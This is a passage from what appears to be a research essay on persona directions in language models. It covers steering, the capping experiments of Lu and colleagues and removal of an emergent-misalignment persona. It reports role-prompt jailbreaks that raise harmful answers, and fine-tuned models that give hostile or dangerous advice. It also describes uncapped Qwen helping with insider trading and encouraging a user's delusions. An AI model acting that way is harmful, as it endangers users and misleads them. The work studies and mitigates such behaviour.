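The Big Five show the same pattern. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found correlations between some of its trait directions, such as agreeableness and openness. According to Zai and colleagues, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) also found that Big Five steering directions depend on one another geometrically, and that even geometrically independent directions may not have independent effects on behaviour. The second result matters more for experiments because a cosine describes only the layer where the researcher adds the vector. Later layers can turn a change along one direction into a change in several traits, so near-zero cosines don't show that steering changes only the intended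 trait.

Side effects also depend on how researchers find the directions. If the extraverts in the sample also tend to be agreeable, an extraversion vector made by subtracting averages will include some agreeableness. Frising and Balcells used regression instead and got Big Five directions that overlapped little. But these directions predicted traits better than they controlled them, so the lower overlap didn't make the experiment better.

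Some correlated changes may be part of the character. If nervous people in the training text are often careless, a prompt for a nervous speaker should also raise both projections. A researcher could measure how much carelessness rises for each unit of nervousness under such prompts and compare that with the 0.6 from steering. Similar ratios would suggest that steering reproduces a combination the model already uses, but they wouldn't show which trait caused the behaviour.

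### Strength and the loss of fluency

As the coefficient grows, the normalised activation gets closer to *v* alone. In the example, a coefficient of 40 removes more than half of the rest of the activation, and we should expect the model's answers to drift from the question and eventually become ungrammatical. Lu and colleagues saw a similar decline at high strengths when they steered away from the Assistant on the jailbreak prompts, although harmful answers also became slightly more common. A judge who grades only harm could record that decline as a change in the rate of harmful answers.

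Zai and colleagues scaled each vector to a fraction of the activation's length, tried many fractions, and discarded any setting at which the model completed fewer than 80% of its questionnaire tasks. This excludes the worst failures but can keep settings at which the model fails to complete up to one task in five. Discarding the failed settings also hides how quickly performance fell, so readers can't tell whether a trait score peaked just before the model broke down.

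The retained strengths vary widely between models. The settings that gave the lowest and highest scores lay between −0.5 and 0.2 times the activation's length in Llama 3.1 8B, and between −0.05 and 0.05 times in Gemma 3 4B. In Gemma, the score for extraverted intuition ranged from 36.0 to 86.0, although the added vector was never longer than 4% of the activation. A vector that short can't change the activation's length by more than 4%, so the weakening of other components can't account for the 50-point range, though correlated traits still could.

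Excessive steering strength might also explain why both traits weakened in 40 of the trait pairs that Zeng and colleagues steered together, since they added both vectors at the highest coefficient. But no pair that included a default trait failed in this way, and strength alone would explain that only if the vectors for default traits were shorter. Repeating the 40 pairs at half strength would help distinguish interference between the traits from excessive combined strength.

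### The mystical voice

When Lu and colleagues steered Llama and Gemma very far from the Assistant, the models began to speak in a theatrical, poetic way. Qwen did the same in their additional transcripts, at strengths beyond those at which it invents human pasts. When asked who it was, a steered Gemma prompted to act as a judge replied, "I am the gavel, the scale of justice held aloft." As a statistician, it called itself a devotee of the statistical gospel. Qwen, as an accountant, claimed to embody the calculator and the spreadsheet.

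These replies are coherent. The judging model had a separate category for incoherent answers and was told to use the mystical category for esoteric or metaphorical speech that still referred to something digital or mechanical. The replies also follow their prompts, mentioning verdicts and precedent in the judge role, and sample sizes and bell curves in the statistician role. So the vector hadn't overridden everything else in the activation.

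There are good reasons to see the mystical voice as more of the same change. Ghosts, bards and prophets lie roughly in the direction of steering, so steering that way can be expected to make a model sound mystical. Among the 240 traits that Lu and colleagues compared with the axis in Qwen, "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic" point away from the Assistant. The base-model results also show the association with mysticism, so it doesn't depend on assistant training.

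The effect changes in kind as steering strength increases. At moderate strength, Qwen becomes a dietitian called Dr. Elara Quinn or a secretary called Evelyn Carter, and neither is a milder version of the mystic that appears at higher strength. These characters could still lie on a single path from the Assistant to a human professional to a bard. But steering far enough along the axis could also push the model beyond every role that prompts can produce. The mystic would then be a product of excessive steering, comparable to the effect of overstimulating the touch neuron.

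We could distinguish these possibilities by measuring the projection when prompts make the model play bards and ghosts. If steering to the same values already brings out the mystical voice, that supports the simpler account, but if the voice appears only beyond the most extreme prompted role, it is a different effect. We can't tell from Lu and colleagues' reported steering strengths alone where a steered projection falls among the prompted ones. We could also steer with random vectors of the same length. If those also produced the mystical voice, it would be a general effect of disturbing the model, with little to do with the persona direction.

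I think the axis explains the content of the voice, because it points toward prophets and enigmatic speakers. But until someone makes these comparisons, the mystical replies aren't evidence about how the model ordinarily plays a mystic.

### Hidden pathways

An activation can be unnatural even when each of its coordinates has an ordinary value. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this for a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the natural states of some class fill a disc of radius *r*, combining the first coordinate of a state at the disc's right edge with the second coordinate of a state at its top edge gives a point *r*√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Steering at a matched strength can move an activation out of the natural region in the same way.

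Grant and colleagues also measured the states that three common techniques produce in real networks. One technique added a difference of averages, as most persona steering does. With all three, the altered states differed from natural ones more than natural states differ from each other. The difference can be harmless if it lies along directions that later layers ignore. It can also activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs but affects the output once someone intervenes.

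They illustrate a hidden pathway with a circuit that reads four numbers, passes them to three units, and adds up the units' outputs. A unit outputs zero unless its input is positive, and a total above zero means "class A". The difference between the average A state and the average B state is δ = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The last row of the table adds a case to their example.

| State | Projection onto δ's direction | Outputs of the three units | Total |
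|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.58 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0.58 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | −0.58 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, plus δ | 0.87 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, plus δ | 0.29 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| B, case 1, plus ⅔δ | 0.58 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Adding δ turns both B states into A, so a researcher who looked only at the answers would count two successes. In case 1, however, δ works only through the third unit, which no natural state activates. In case 2, it works through the first unit, which natural A states also use.

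Checking the matching condition would have revealed the error. A coefficient of 1 is right on average, but it raises the projection of the case 1 state to 0.87, beyond the 0.58 of both natural A states. At two-thirds of that strength, the projection matches theirs, the third unit stays inactive, and the answer remains B. Researchers who calibrate strength on averages can therefore set it too high for a particular prompt.

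Altered states can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues add a contextual input and a third class, C, to their circuit. The steered state still gives A in many contexts, but it switches to C at a level of the input where a natural state wouldn't. Similarly, a model steered toward a pirate persona might answer "Who are you?" as expected but fail unexpectedly when a user asks for code.

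Matching does not solve an older problem. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues showed that a researcher can swap part of an activation between two prompts and get the expected answer through a pathway that is normally dormant. Suppose an activation is (*a*, *b*, *c*), and *b* + *c* is the score for talking like a pirate. A neutral prompt gives (0, 0, 0) and a pirate prompt gives (1, 0, 1). Later layers ignore *a*, although it tracks the role, and they would respond to *b*, although it never varies, so the difference in score between the two prompts comes entirely from *c*.

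Now test the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. Its projection is 0 under the neutral prompt and 0.71 under the pirate prompt.

- Adding 0.71 along it to the neutral state gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the pirate score rises from 0 to 0.5.
- Subtracting 0.71 along it from the pirate state gives (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the score falls from 1 to 0.5.

The pirate prompt changes the projection, and raising or lowering the projection changes the score, with values matched exactly throughout. Yet none of the prompt's normal effect on the score passes through this direction. The direction would still pass the matched experiments of Craver and colleagues, because they check only the component's value.

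Most persona directions are safe from this illusion. Subtracting the averages gives (1, 0, 1), which has no component along *b* because the value there never varies. The risk is greater when an algorithm searches for whatever direction produces the desired answer.

Liu and Chen (2026) report in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* that Wu and colleagues, replying to Makelov and colleagues, disputed how often such cases arise in practice. To address the dispute, Liu and Chen built hidden pathways themselves. They added units to four language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, and set the units' thresholds so that no test prompt activated them. They then intervened on the models' choice between "he" and "she" or "is" and "are", and switched the added units off to see which successes depended on them. When they trained a direction to change the pronoun, 81% to 100% of its successes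 came mostly from hidden pathways that drove individual neurons outside their normal range.

The results were more reassuring in models without added units. Liu and Chen looked for successful interventions in which abnormal activity in later neurons supplied more than a typical decision's worth of support. When they added a difference of averages, at most 0.2% of the successes were of this kind. This is the best evidence here that persona steering usually avoids hidden pathways, but the experiments tested grammar and pronouns, and choosing a character may involve far more of the network. The check also caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which each neuron stayed in its normal range and only the combination was abnormal, compared with 80% to 94% of those in which individual neurons left that range.

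### Controls for steering

Adding a random vector of the same length as the persona vector shows what a push of that size does regardless of direction. In the worked example, a vector of length 12 at right angles to the activation would lengthen it to 23.3 and weaken its original contents by about 14%, close to the 18% from steering with the persona vector. If the character changes only with the persona vector, dilution is an unlikely explanation. This control can't rule out effects from correlated traits, because a random direction in a space of 5,000 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.014 with any given trait. It would change bluntness by about 0.17, compared with 4.8 for the persona vector.

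Zeng and colleagues also mention vectors from shuffled labels as a possible control. The researcher shuffles the labels for which answers show the trait, subtracts the averages, and scales the result to the same length. Such a vector is a harder test than a random one because it tends to lie along directions in which activations vary. But the researcher still has to steer with the bluntness vector and compare the effects to find out whether bluntness is responsible.

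**Orthogonalised directions.** To avoid changing bluntness, a researcher can subtract the overlap:

*v*′ = (*v* − 0.4*w*) / √(1 − 0.4²)

A coefficient of 12 along *v*′ raises the persona projection by 11.0 and leaves the bluntness projection unchanged at that layer. If the character still changes, it did not need a change in bluntness at that layer to do so. The method controls only for the traits the researcher lists, and later layers can still reintroduce bluntness.

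Removing one overlap between trait directions does little harm, but the harm accumulates as more are removed. When *Activation-Space Personality Steering* made all its trait directions orthogonal, steering became much less effective. The paper attributes this to the loss of shared structure that coherent text depends on, and reports that the directions moved away from the model's natural activations. Reducing side effects this way can therefore cause a problem similar to excessive steering strength. The weaker effect is also ambiguous, because orthogonalizing may have removed a confound or part of the character.

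Keeping the projection within the range measured on the same question satisfies the quantitative part of the matching condition. In the example, it also cuts dilution to 2.5%. The smaller coefficient reduces the change in bluntness from 4.8 to 1.2, but it shrinks the rest of the push in the same proportion, so bluntness makes up as large a share as before. A projection within the measured range also doesn't guarantee that the model's overall state is one that would occur without steering.

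A dose-response curve, which measures an effect at many steering strengths, shows whether the effect begins within the natural range or only beyond it. It can also reveal reversals. For example, when Sun and Zhang used an altruism vector to steer Qwen strongly towards selfishness, the model became more generous again. The start of the curve is the most informative part because dilution is small there. In the example, it is only 0.6% at a coefficient of 1, so an effect at that strength probably has another cause. But bluntness increases in proportion to the coefficient from the start, so a smooth curve can't separate the effect of the persona from that of a correlated trait.

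A curve showing only the share of replies from anyone but the Assistant might rise steadily and hide a change of speaker from an economist to an oracle. Lu and colleagues avoid this by plotting human, nonhuman and mystical replies separately.

Preserving the activation's length does not prevent dilution. If a researcher rescales the steered activation to its original length of 20, the next layer's normalised input is the same as it would be without rescaling. If the researcher instead holds the length at 20 while setting the projection to 14, the rest of the activation has to shrink by 28%, more than under ordinary steering.

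More ambitious methods are designed to return the whole activation to the natural region. Liu and Chen describe how Luo and colleagues train a model of ordinary activations and use it to correct steered ones. Grant and colleagues add a penalty when training a direction, to keep altered states near natural states of the intended kind. In a small artificial task, the penalty reduced a measure of the gap between altered and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller gap doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

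Their own circuit also shows that a region that looks natural can include points that no input produces. If we move the case 1 state to the nearest mixture of the two natural A states, we get (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the midpoint between them. The hidden unit becomes inactive, but the total is zero, so the circuit doesn't classify the midpoint as A either.

Liu and Chen found that distance from natural activations was a poor way to detect misleading interventions. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a success through a planted pathway above a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural states. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can change the answer through a hidden pathway, while a genuine change often takes a larger push.

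They had more success by looking at later layers. They reran each intervention while holding later neurons to the ranges seen in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. Scores were 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when only the combination of neuron values was abnormal. Applying the test to characters would first require prompts that reliably produce the same character as steering, to provide natural runs for comparison. No such runs exist for a character that appears only under steering.

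## Removal experiments: what deleting or limiting the direction shows

Removal experiments always have natural runs for comparison, because they start with a character that the model's prompt or training already produces. The researcher removes the projection onto the direction and checks whether the character survives. This is the inhibition test in Craver and colleagues' theory. The researcher can't safely infer that the direction was part of the character if the character disappears, or that it wasn't if the character survives.

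### Three ways to remove a projection

Zero removal subtracts everything that an activation has along the direction *v*:

*h*′ = *h* − ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ *v*

Mean removal does the same and then adds back an average projection μ, which the researcher measures on some reference set of text:

*h*′ = *h* − ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ *v* + μ*v*

Capping changes the activation only if its projection is on the wrong side of a limit τ. Lu and colleagues use a lower limit:

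*h*′ = *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

When the projection is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. When it is below τ, the formula adds exactly the shortfall.

Suppose an Assistant answer has a projection of 20 and a mystic's answer has a projection of 2. Their mean is 11, and the researcher sets the cap at 15.

| Method | Assistant's projection | Mystic's projection |
|---|---|---|
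| No removal | 20 | 2 |
| Zero removal | 0 | 0 |
| Mean removal | 11 | 11 |
| Capping | 20 | 15 |

All three methods amount to steering with a coefficient that depends on the activation. Zero removal shifts the Assistant's activation by −20, which could be more than a steering experiment would use. It also leaves the Assistant with almost the same projection as the mystic, so an experiment meant to delete the Assistant direction may instead steer the model towards mysticism.

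The network may also never produce a projection of zero. If projections on ordinary text range from 30 to 50, zero removal creates an off-distribution activation, 30 units below the lowest natural value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the more general point that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for part of a model. Mean removal is usually safer, although in the example neither speaker has a projection equal to the mean, 11. Resample ablation replaces the value with one from a different prompt, so the new projection is at least natural on its own.

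### The capping experiment

Lu and colleagues designed capping to keep a model close to its default Assistant. They collected projections from 912,000 answers by the Assistant and other roles, and tried limits at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th percentile, which is roughly where the average Assistant answer falls, gave the best trade-off between reducing harm and preserving ability. Since the axis points towards the Assistant, that average should be higher than most role-playing answers, so the percentiles are presumably counted down from the Assistant end. A floor at the Assistant's average also raises ordinary Assistant answers that fall below it, so capping doesn't only limit other characters.

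The researchers capped the direction at every token and tried bands of adjacent layers at several depths. The best settings were 8 layers in Qwen 3 32B (46 to 53 of 64) and 16 in Llama 3.3 70B (56 to 71 of 80). They measured harm with the same kind of role-prompt jailbreaks as in the steering test, and ability with four benchmarks: 541 problems on following instructions, 1,400 on general knowledge, 1,000 on school mathematics and 171 on emotional intelligence. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%. The benchmark scores stayed about level, and some settings raised them slightly. Lu and colleagues chose the settings using these same results, so the reduction might be smaller on new prompts.

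In this inhibition experiment, the role prompt is the input, the harmful answer is the output, and the low projection between them is the candidate component. The cap replaces a low projection with a value that the Assistant ordinarily has, so it matches natural activity better than setting the projection to zero. Benchmark scores also stayed stable, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation for the result.

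The experiment limits departures from the Assistant, so it doesn't directly show whether the Assistant depends on a high projection. A researcher could test that by replacing "min" with "max" in the formula, which turns the floor into a ceiling. If the Assistant does depend on a high projection, it should disappear under a neutral prompt when the ceiling is set at a typical role-player's value.

### What survives the cap

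A 60% reduction from the unsteered harm rates would leave about 26% to 35% of the answers harmful, compared with under 5% when the questions were asked without role prompts. The cap therefore removed somewhat more than three fifths of the increase that the role prompts produced. If role prompts caused harm only by lowering the projection, the cap should have removed all of it.

Some of the remaining harm probably depends on which role the prompt describes. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues combined 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to make 2,750 opening exchanges, then followed each with 440 harmful questions. The projection during the opening had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the later rate of harmful answers. Squaring those correlations shows that the projection accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate between openings, so most of the variation came from something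 else. For example, the malice of a demon role could remain after the cap if it lies along another direction.

Lu and colleagues also found that they had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. If all the influence of a role prompt passed through the projection at one layer, capping that layer would have been enough. Later layers may be lowering the projection again, using information from the rest of the activation or from earlier tokens. In that case, the candidate component would be the projection across a band of layers. But a cap at one layer could also just be too weak. The axis differs slightly from layer to layer, so a floor at layer 46 isn't exactly a floor at layer 47, and repeated caps may add up to a larger push. Researchers could compare the band with one cap that adds the same total at the first layer. If the single cap did much less, that would suggest that later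 layers undo the change.

As in the steering test, the harm score doesn't measure who is speaking. In one case study, a user told Qwen to be an information broker who arranges insider trading. Without capping, the broker supplied unethical information. With capping, Qwen refused the requests or suggested ethical alternatives, which a judge of harm would record as a complete success, but it still played the broker. In another conversation, a user came to believe that they were developing a theory of AI sentience. Uncapped Qwen encouraged them and dismissed their family's concern, while capped Qwen hedged and nudged them towards healthier behaviour. In both cases, the cap changed how the speaker treats people. Repeating the "Who are you?" test with the cap in place would show whether the speaker's identity changes too.

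### Removing a misaligned character

A role prompt stays in the conversation, so the model can still use it after the researcher removes a projection. Fine-tuning can produce a character without a prompt. When researchers train a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, it sometimes starts giving hostile or dangerous answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, credit Soligo and colleagues (2025) with finding directions that converge across such models and that researchers can steer and remove.

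For their own removal test, Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice. They computed a direction by subtracting the model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. They then removed the activations' projection onto that direction while the model answered eight open-ended questions. A second model graded 800 answers in each condition for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

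| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 21.4% |
| The model's own, in the most effective band of layers | 9.8% |
| The model's own, in all layers | 3.1%, with a loss of coherence |
| Random | about 22% |
| One from a model trained on insecure code | no comparable fall |

The fall to 9.8% is the most informative result. Coherence stayed about the same as in the random control, so the model hadn't simply become worse at writing. The fall to 3.1% is harder to interpret. Incoherent answers can't count as misaligned under this scoring, so removal could have lowered the score just by garbling the text.

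The direction from the insecure-code model had no comparable effect, which is evidence against the idea that every harmful dataset brings out the same misaligned character. Drake and Eberstadt compared the directions from four datasets after correcting for the few axes along which all activations tend to vary. The cosine similarity was 0.27 between the code and medical directions and between 0.03 and 0.12 for the other pairs. They conclude that these personas share only part of a subspace.

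Separately fine-tuned models may use attention heads, the units in each layer that move information between token positions, in similar locations to produce misaligned answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced misalignment directions back to these heads. Three of the five most important head locations were the same in every fine-tuned model, and swapping activations from those locations between models partly worked. However, the same heads could write different directions into the residual stream, so the shared locations don't imply that the models share a direction.

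Removing a random direction is a useful control only if it changes the model's output. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) checked this in a removal experiment on a particular response mode. The researchers fitted a direction on 50 items and tested it on 50 others, then swapped the two halves. The model answered each test item once unmodified, once with the fitted direction removed, and once with a random direction removed. Removing the random direction changed the wording of 42 of the 50 answers in one half and 44 of the 50 in the other, but preserved the behaviour.

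To compare conditions, the paper used McNemar's test, which counts only the items whose label changed. If ten items lost the behaviour and none gained it, the probability of a result this lopsided by chance would be 2 × (½)¹⁰, or about 0.002. The directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.82, so they didn't depend heavily on the choice of items.

### What a loss of behaviour establishes

Ideally, a positive result shows that without this projection, the behaviour does not arise in these conditions. In the "do" notation, with *p* for the projection and *B* for the background:

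P(behaviour | do(*p* = *p*₀), *B*) ≈ 0, while P(behaviour | *B*) is well above 0

Drake and Eberstadt's result supports a graded version of this claim. Removing the projection at matched coherence prevented about 54% of the misaligned answers, so most of them depended on it, but the behaviour could still arise without it. They acknowledge this but call the persona causally necessary.

A direction can be necessary in this sense and still be only a background condition. The network might need some constant value along *v* to write fluent prose at all, in which case zero removal would stop it from producing the pirate or any other speaker. Comparing zero removal with mean removal can reveal this, because zero removal deletes both the constant value and any variation from prompt to prompt, while mean removal deletes only the variation. If the pirate disappears under zero removal but survives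 mean removal, the network probably needs only the constant value. If the pirate also disappears under mean removal, the variation likely matters.

Researchers should also check what other abilities the model loses when they remove a direction. If removing a pirate direction also stops the model from playing a lawyer, the direction may help the model take on any role, or it may have nothing to do with roles.

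The same uncertainty applies to removing parts of the network. *Steering at the Source* (2026) used role prompts to give Qwen2.5-7B various traits, then zeroed selected attention heads one after another. Trait scores fell sharply when the zeroed heads were in three particular layers, but hardly changed when they were random heads or prominent heads in two other layers. The paper concludes that the heads in those three layers specialise in style and persona. But if these heads carry the role instruction from the prompt to the answer, zeroing them may only block that instruction. They would still be part of how the model takes on a prompted role, but perhaps not part of a character that comes from training. Zeroing the same heads in a model fine-tuned to have the trait would help separate these explanations.

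### When removal changes nothing

A negative result means little if the behaviour was absent to begin with. *The Pain Axis* (2026) reports that steering along a "pain" direction makes models express distress, but that removing it left behaviour essentially unchanged in 24 of 25 models, with every technique the researchers tried. They confirmed that removal had worked by measuring the projection onto the direction as the model wrote. However, the paper warns that without steering, the models showed no distress to remove. They mostly agreed with the user or said that AI has no feelings. Drake and Eberstadt avoided this problem by choosing a fine-tuned model that already gave many misaligned answers.

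Even when the behaviour is present, the rest of the network may compensate for the deleted direction. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers removed one attention layer's contribution to recalling a fact, another layer made up for it. This happened even though the network had been trained without randomly switching off units, a common technique that might be expected to encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) removed individual attention heads from Pythia-1B, a small open model, and tested it on a million tokens of its training text. The network partly made up for the loss of many heads, including some in the last layer. These studies concerned the prediction of text and facts, so how much networks compensate when the removed part is involved in producing a character is still an open question.

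Some compensation may happen without a backup. Suppose an activation has length 20 and its projection onto the persona direction is 12. The rest of it has length √(20² − 12²) = 16. Zero removal leaves only that part, and when the next layer normalises its input, everything in that part becomes 25% larger than it would have been without the removal. The removal therefore strengthens any other direction in that part that favours the same character.

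To look for compensation, a researcher could remove the projection at one layer and measure it again several layers later. If it has returned, the network has rebuilt it. If it hasn't returned but the model still talks like a pirate, the pirate character doesn't depend on this projection after that point.

Fine-tuning gives compensation more time to develop. Drake and Eberstadt trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the misaligned persona. The steering raised the average rate of misaligned answers across three training runs from 24.2% to 49.7%, while steering with random vectors of the same length gave rates of 15.5% to 19.4%. They attribute the increase to training, which offset the steering by building the persona in more strongly. This is evidence that the persona helped the model fit the medical data, even though steering against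 it made the misalignment worse.

### A model with two routes

Suppose a language model talks like a pirate if either of two signals is on. The signal *x* passes through the persona direction, and *y* comes from heads that read the word "pirate" in the prompt. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives a simple formula for such a case:

pirate = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*)

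Here ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. A pirate prompt switches on both signals.

| Experiment | *x* | *y* | Pirate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove *x* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove *y* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the signals one at a time would make it look as if neither mattered. Removing both shows that the pirate depends on at least one of them, and comparing the last row with the two above it shows that either is enough when the other is missing. Steering also reveals both signals, because adding either one to a neutral prompt produces a pirate.

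The pattern reverses if the pirate persona needs both signals, as in pirate = ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1). Removing either signal then stops the persona, while adding only one to a neutral prompt does nothing. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) covers both cases. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that removing signals can't recover all the inputs when any one of them is enough, and that restoring signals can't do so when the network needs both. It also proves that either method works when the effects add up.

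When a direction steers well but removing it does nothing, there may be a second route, or the steering may have used an artificial route that the model doesn't normally take. Removing *y* can help decide between these explanations. If removing *x* makes a difference under an ordinary pirate prompt with *y* gone, *x* was already carrying a natural signal.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) distinguishes this situation, where both routes are active, from one where the backup becomes active only after the main route fails. In the second situation, neither measuring activity under a pirate prompt nor removing only the backup would reveal it. The researcher has to disable the main route first. The paper argues that removal methods probably miss many components in both situations, because redundancy is common in neural networks.

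Backups are often only partial. Suppose *x* = 0.8 and *y* = 0.6, and the result is the share of answers in which the pirate speaks. With both signals present, the share is 1. Removing *x* lowers it to 0.6, a loss of 0.4, and removing *y* lowers it to 0.8, a loss of 0.2. Removing both lowers it to 0, a loss of 1. The separate losses add up to only 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 is the part that each route can supply when the other is removed.

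Removing parts one after another, as *Steering at the Source* did with attention heads, can reveal such backups, but the order affects the result. In the two-route model with full-strength signals, the first removal has no effect and the second appears to account for the whole effect, whichever route comes second. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since the 19 components that describe 70% of Llama's role space form 171 pairs and 524,287 possible sets. Larger removals also do more damage, so each must be compared with removing random sets of the same number of directions.

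### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

The two-route model is a problem for any theory that says removing a component must make a difference. Craver and colleagues accept that their tests miss redundant parts, such as a second kidney, and suggest that an idea Mark Couch and Jens Harbecke drew from the philosopher John Mackie's analysis of causes may help. When a short circuit burns down a house, it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the fire, including oxygen and something to burn. The short circuit wasn't sufficient by itself, and it isn't necessary for house fires in general, since a lantern could have started one.

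Couch, in *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance*, defines components the same way, except that the set of parts realises the capacity instead of causing it. If a structure has parts *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*, and *A*, *B* and *C* together are enough for some capacity but no two of them are, those three are components and *D* is not. Harbecke's regularity theory of constitution also treats components as necessary parts of sufficient sets. *Regularity Constitution and the Location of Mechanistic Levels* (2015) adds rules for deciding whether two mechanisms belong to the same level.

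For the pirate, let *R* be everything else in the network that the performance requires:

pirate if and only if (*R* and *x*) or (*R* and *y*)

The set {*R*, *x*} is sufficient, but not without *x*, so *x* is a component. The same reasoning makes *y* a component. A signal *z* that tracks whether the user is polite is not a component, because {*R*, *x*, *z*} remains sufficient without *z*. To test *x*, the researcher removes *y* and then compares answers with and without *x*. Removing *x* alone changes nothing, but this is no longer evidence against *x* being a component.

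Couch's own reply is that a kidney is necessary on a particular occasion for the filtering it actually does then, even if the other kidney could have done it. This works for kidneys because each filters its own share of the blood. It is less convincing for a pirate's answer when both routes are active, because there may be no part of the text that belongs to *x* alone. Looking for minimal sufficient sets avoids dividing the answer between *x* and *y*.

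The regularity account handles backups but not background conditions. Oxygen is a necessary part of the set of conditions that burned down the house, just as the short circuit is. If grammatical sentences need a standing value along some direction, that value belongs to *R* and counts as a component of the pirate by the same criterion as *x*. Requiring components to be parts of the network wouldn't exclude this value. To tell what is specific to the pirate, we would still need evidence that the value changes when the character changes.

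Couch also notes that Mackie's theory is deterministic, while a language model normally chooses its words at random from a distribution. A set of activations can therefore be sufficient only for a certain probability that the pirate speaks, and the threshold can affect which signals count as components. In the example with *x* = 0.8 and *y* = 0.6, if a set is sufficient when the pirate speaks in at least half the answers, either signal is enough and both are components. At a threshold of 0.7, only *x* is enough, so *y* is redundant. At 0.9, neither is enough alone, and *y* is a component again. Researchers should therefore fix the threshold before they see the results, or report the verdict at several thresholds.

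## Prompting and fine-tuning as interventions on the whole character

Steering and removal both intervene on a part of the model, the persona direction. Craver's 2007 criterion also requires experiments that change the whole character and check whether the projection onto that direction changes too. Role prompts and fine-tuning are ordinary ways to change a model's character without targeting any particular direction. A role prompt changes the network's input, and fine-tuning changes its weights.

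### From the role prompt to the reply

Suppose a user tells a model to be a pirate and asks what it thinks of taxes. Attention heads move information from the prompt to the position where the answer will begin, which helps set the middle-layer projection there. Later layers use that state along with the rest of the prompt, and the program picks a first token, perhaps "Arr". The program then adds that token to the text and runs the computation again for the next position.

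From the second token of the answer on, the projection depends on the answer so far as well as the prompt, because the network also takes the pirate's earlier words as input. The projection at one token is therefore partly an effect of the text before it and helps to cause the text that follows. Lu and colleagues average the projection over all the tokens of an answer, which mixes cause and effect. Measuring it at the end of the prompt would avoid this.

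### Common cause or starting condition

If Baumgartner and Gebharter are right that nobody can intervene on a whole with respect to its parts, the prompt can only be a common cause of the character and the projection. Baumgartner and Casini accept this reading. On their view, a role prompt that changes both is another cause that fails to change the character without also changing the projection.

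Craver and colleagues reject the idea that a prompt intervenes on the whole character, and treat the prompt as the starting condition of a process that ends in the reply. Under Woodward's amended definition, the prompt can count as an intervention on the character itself, but this faces the circularity Krickel pointed out. A role prompt alone is of little use in Krickel's own account, because it comes before the performance and so can't be one of its phases.

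The common-cause and starting-condition readings predict the same measurements. Baumgartner and Casini point out that the activation test alone also fits a case where the prompt changes the projection but produces the reply by a separate path. The next step on the common-cause reading is to look for a prompt that changes the character without changing the projection, or the reverse, while on the starting-condition reading it is to remove or impose the projection. Prompting a model to adopt a character therefore supplies the top-down half of the mutual-manipulability test, but it shows only that the prompt affects the projection.

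### Directions built to respond to role prompts

Even that result can be empty, because the Assistant Axis comes from answers to role prompts. The effect that this builds in can be large. Suppose two sets of 1,200 answers come from exactly the same speaker, and each activation consists of 5,000 independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. The two averages will still differ slightly in every dimension. The expected squared length of their difference is

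2 × 5,000 / 1,200 ≈ 8.3

so its length is about 2.9. If a researcher turns this difference into a direction and measures the same answers along it, the two sets will lie 2.9 apart, on a scale where single answers have a standard deviation of about 1. It would look like an overwhelming effect, and it would vanish on fresh answers. Real activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so the artefact should usually be smaller.

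Using new roles and new questions removes this artefact, but not the features that all role prompts share. Each prompt is an instruction to pretend, and each successful answer omits the usual statement about being an AI. A direction that tracked either feature would respond to every role prompt.

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) separates some of these possibilities by extracting directions from three kinds of text: the instruction and question alone, the instruction and question followed by an answer that shows the behaviour, and the answer alone. A direction from prompts alone may represent the request for a pirate, because the text contains no pirate speech. A direction from answers alone can't include the request, because the network never reads it. The study compares the sources by how well their directions steer. A better test of circularity would be to take the direction from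 answers alone and measure the projection onto it at the end of a role prompt, before the model has written anything. If the projection moved there, the request and the performance would share something that the extraction hadn't introduced.

### Mentioning a pirate and playing one

A prompt can also mention a character without asking the model to be one. Four prompts would distinguish these two cases. The projections here are made up.

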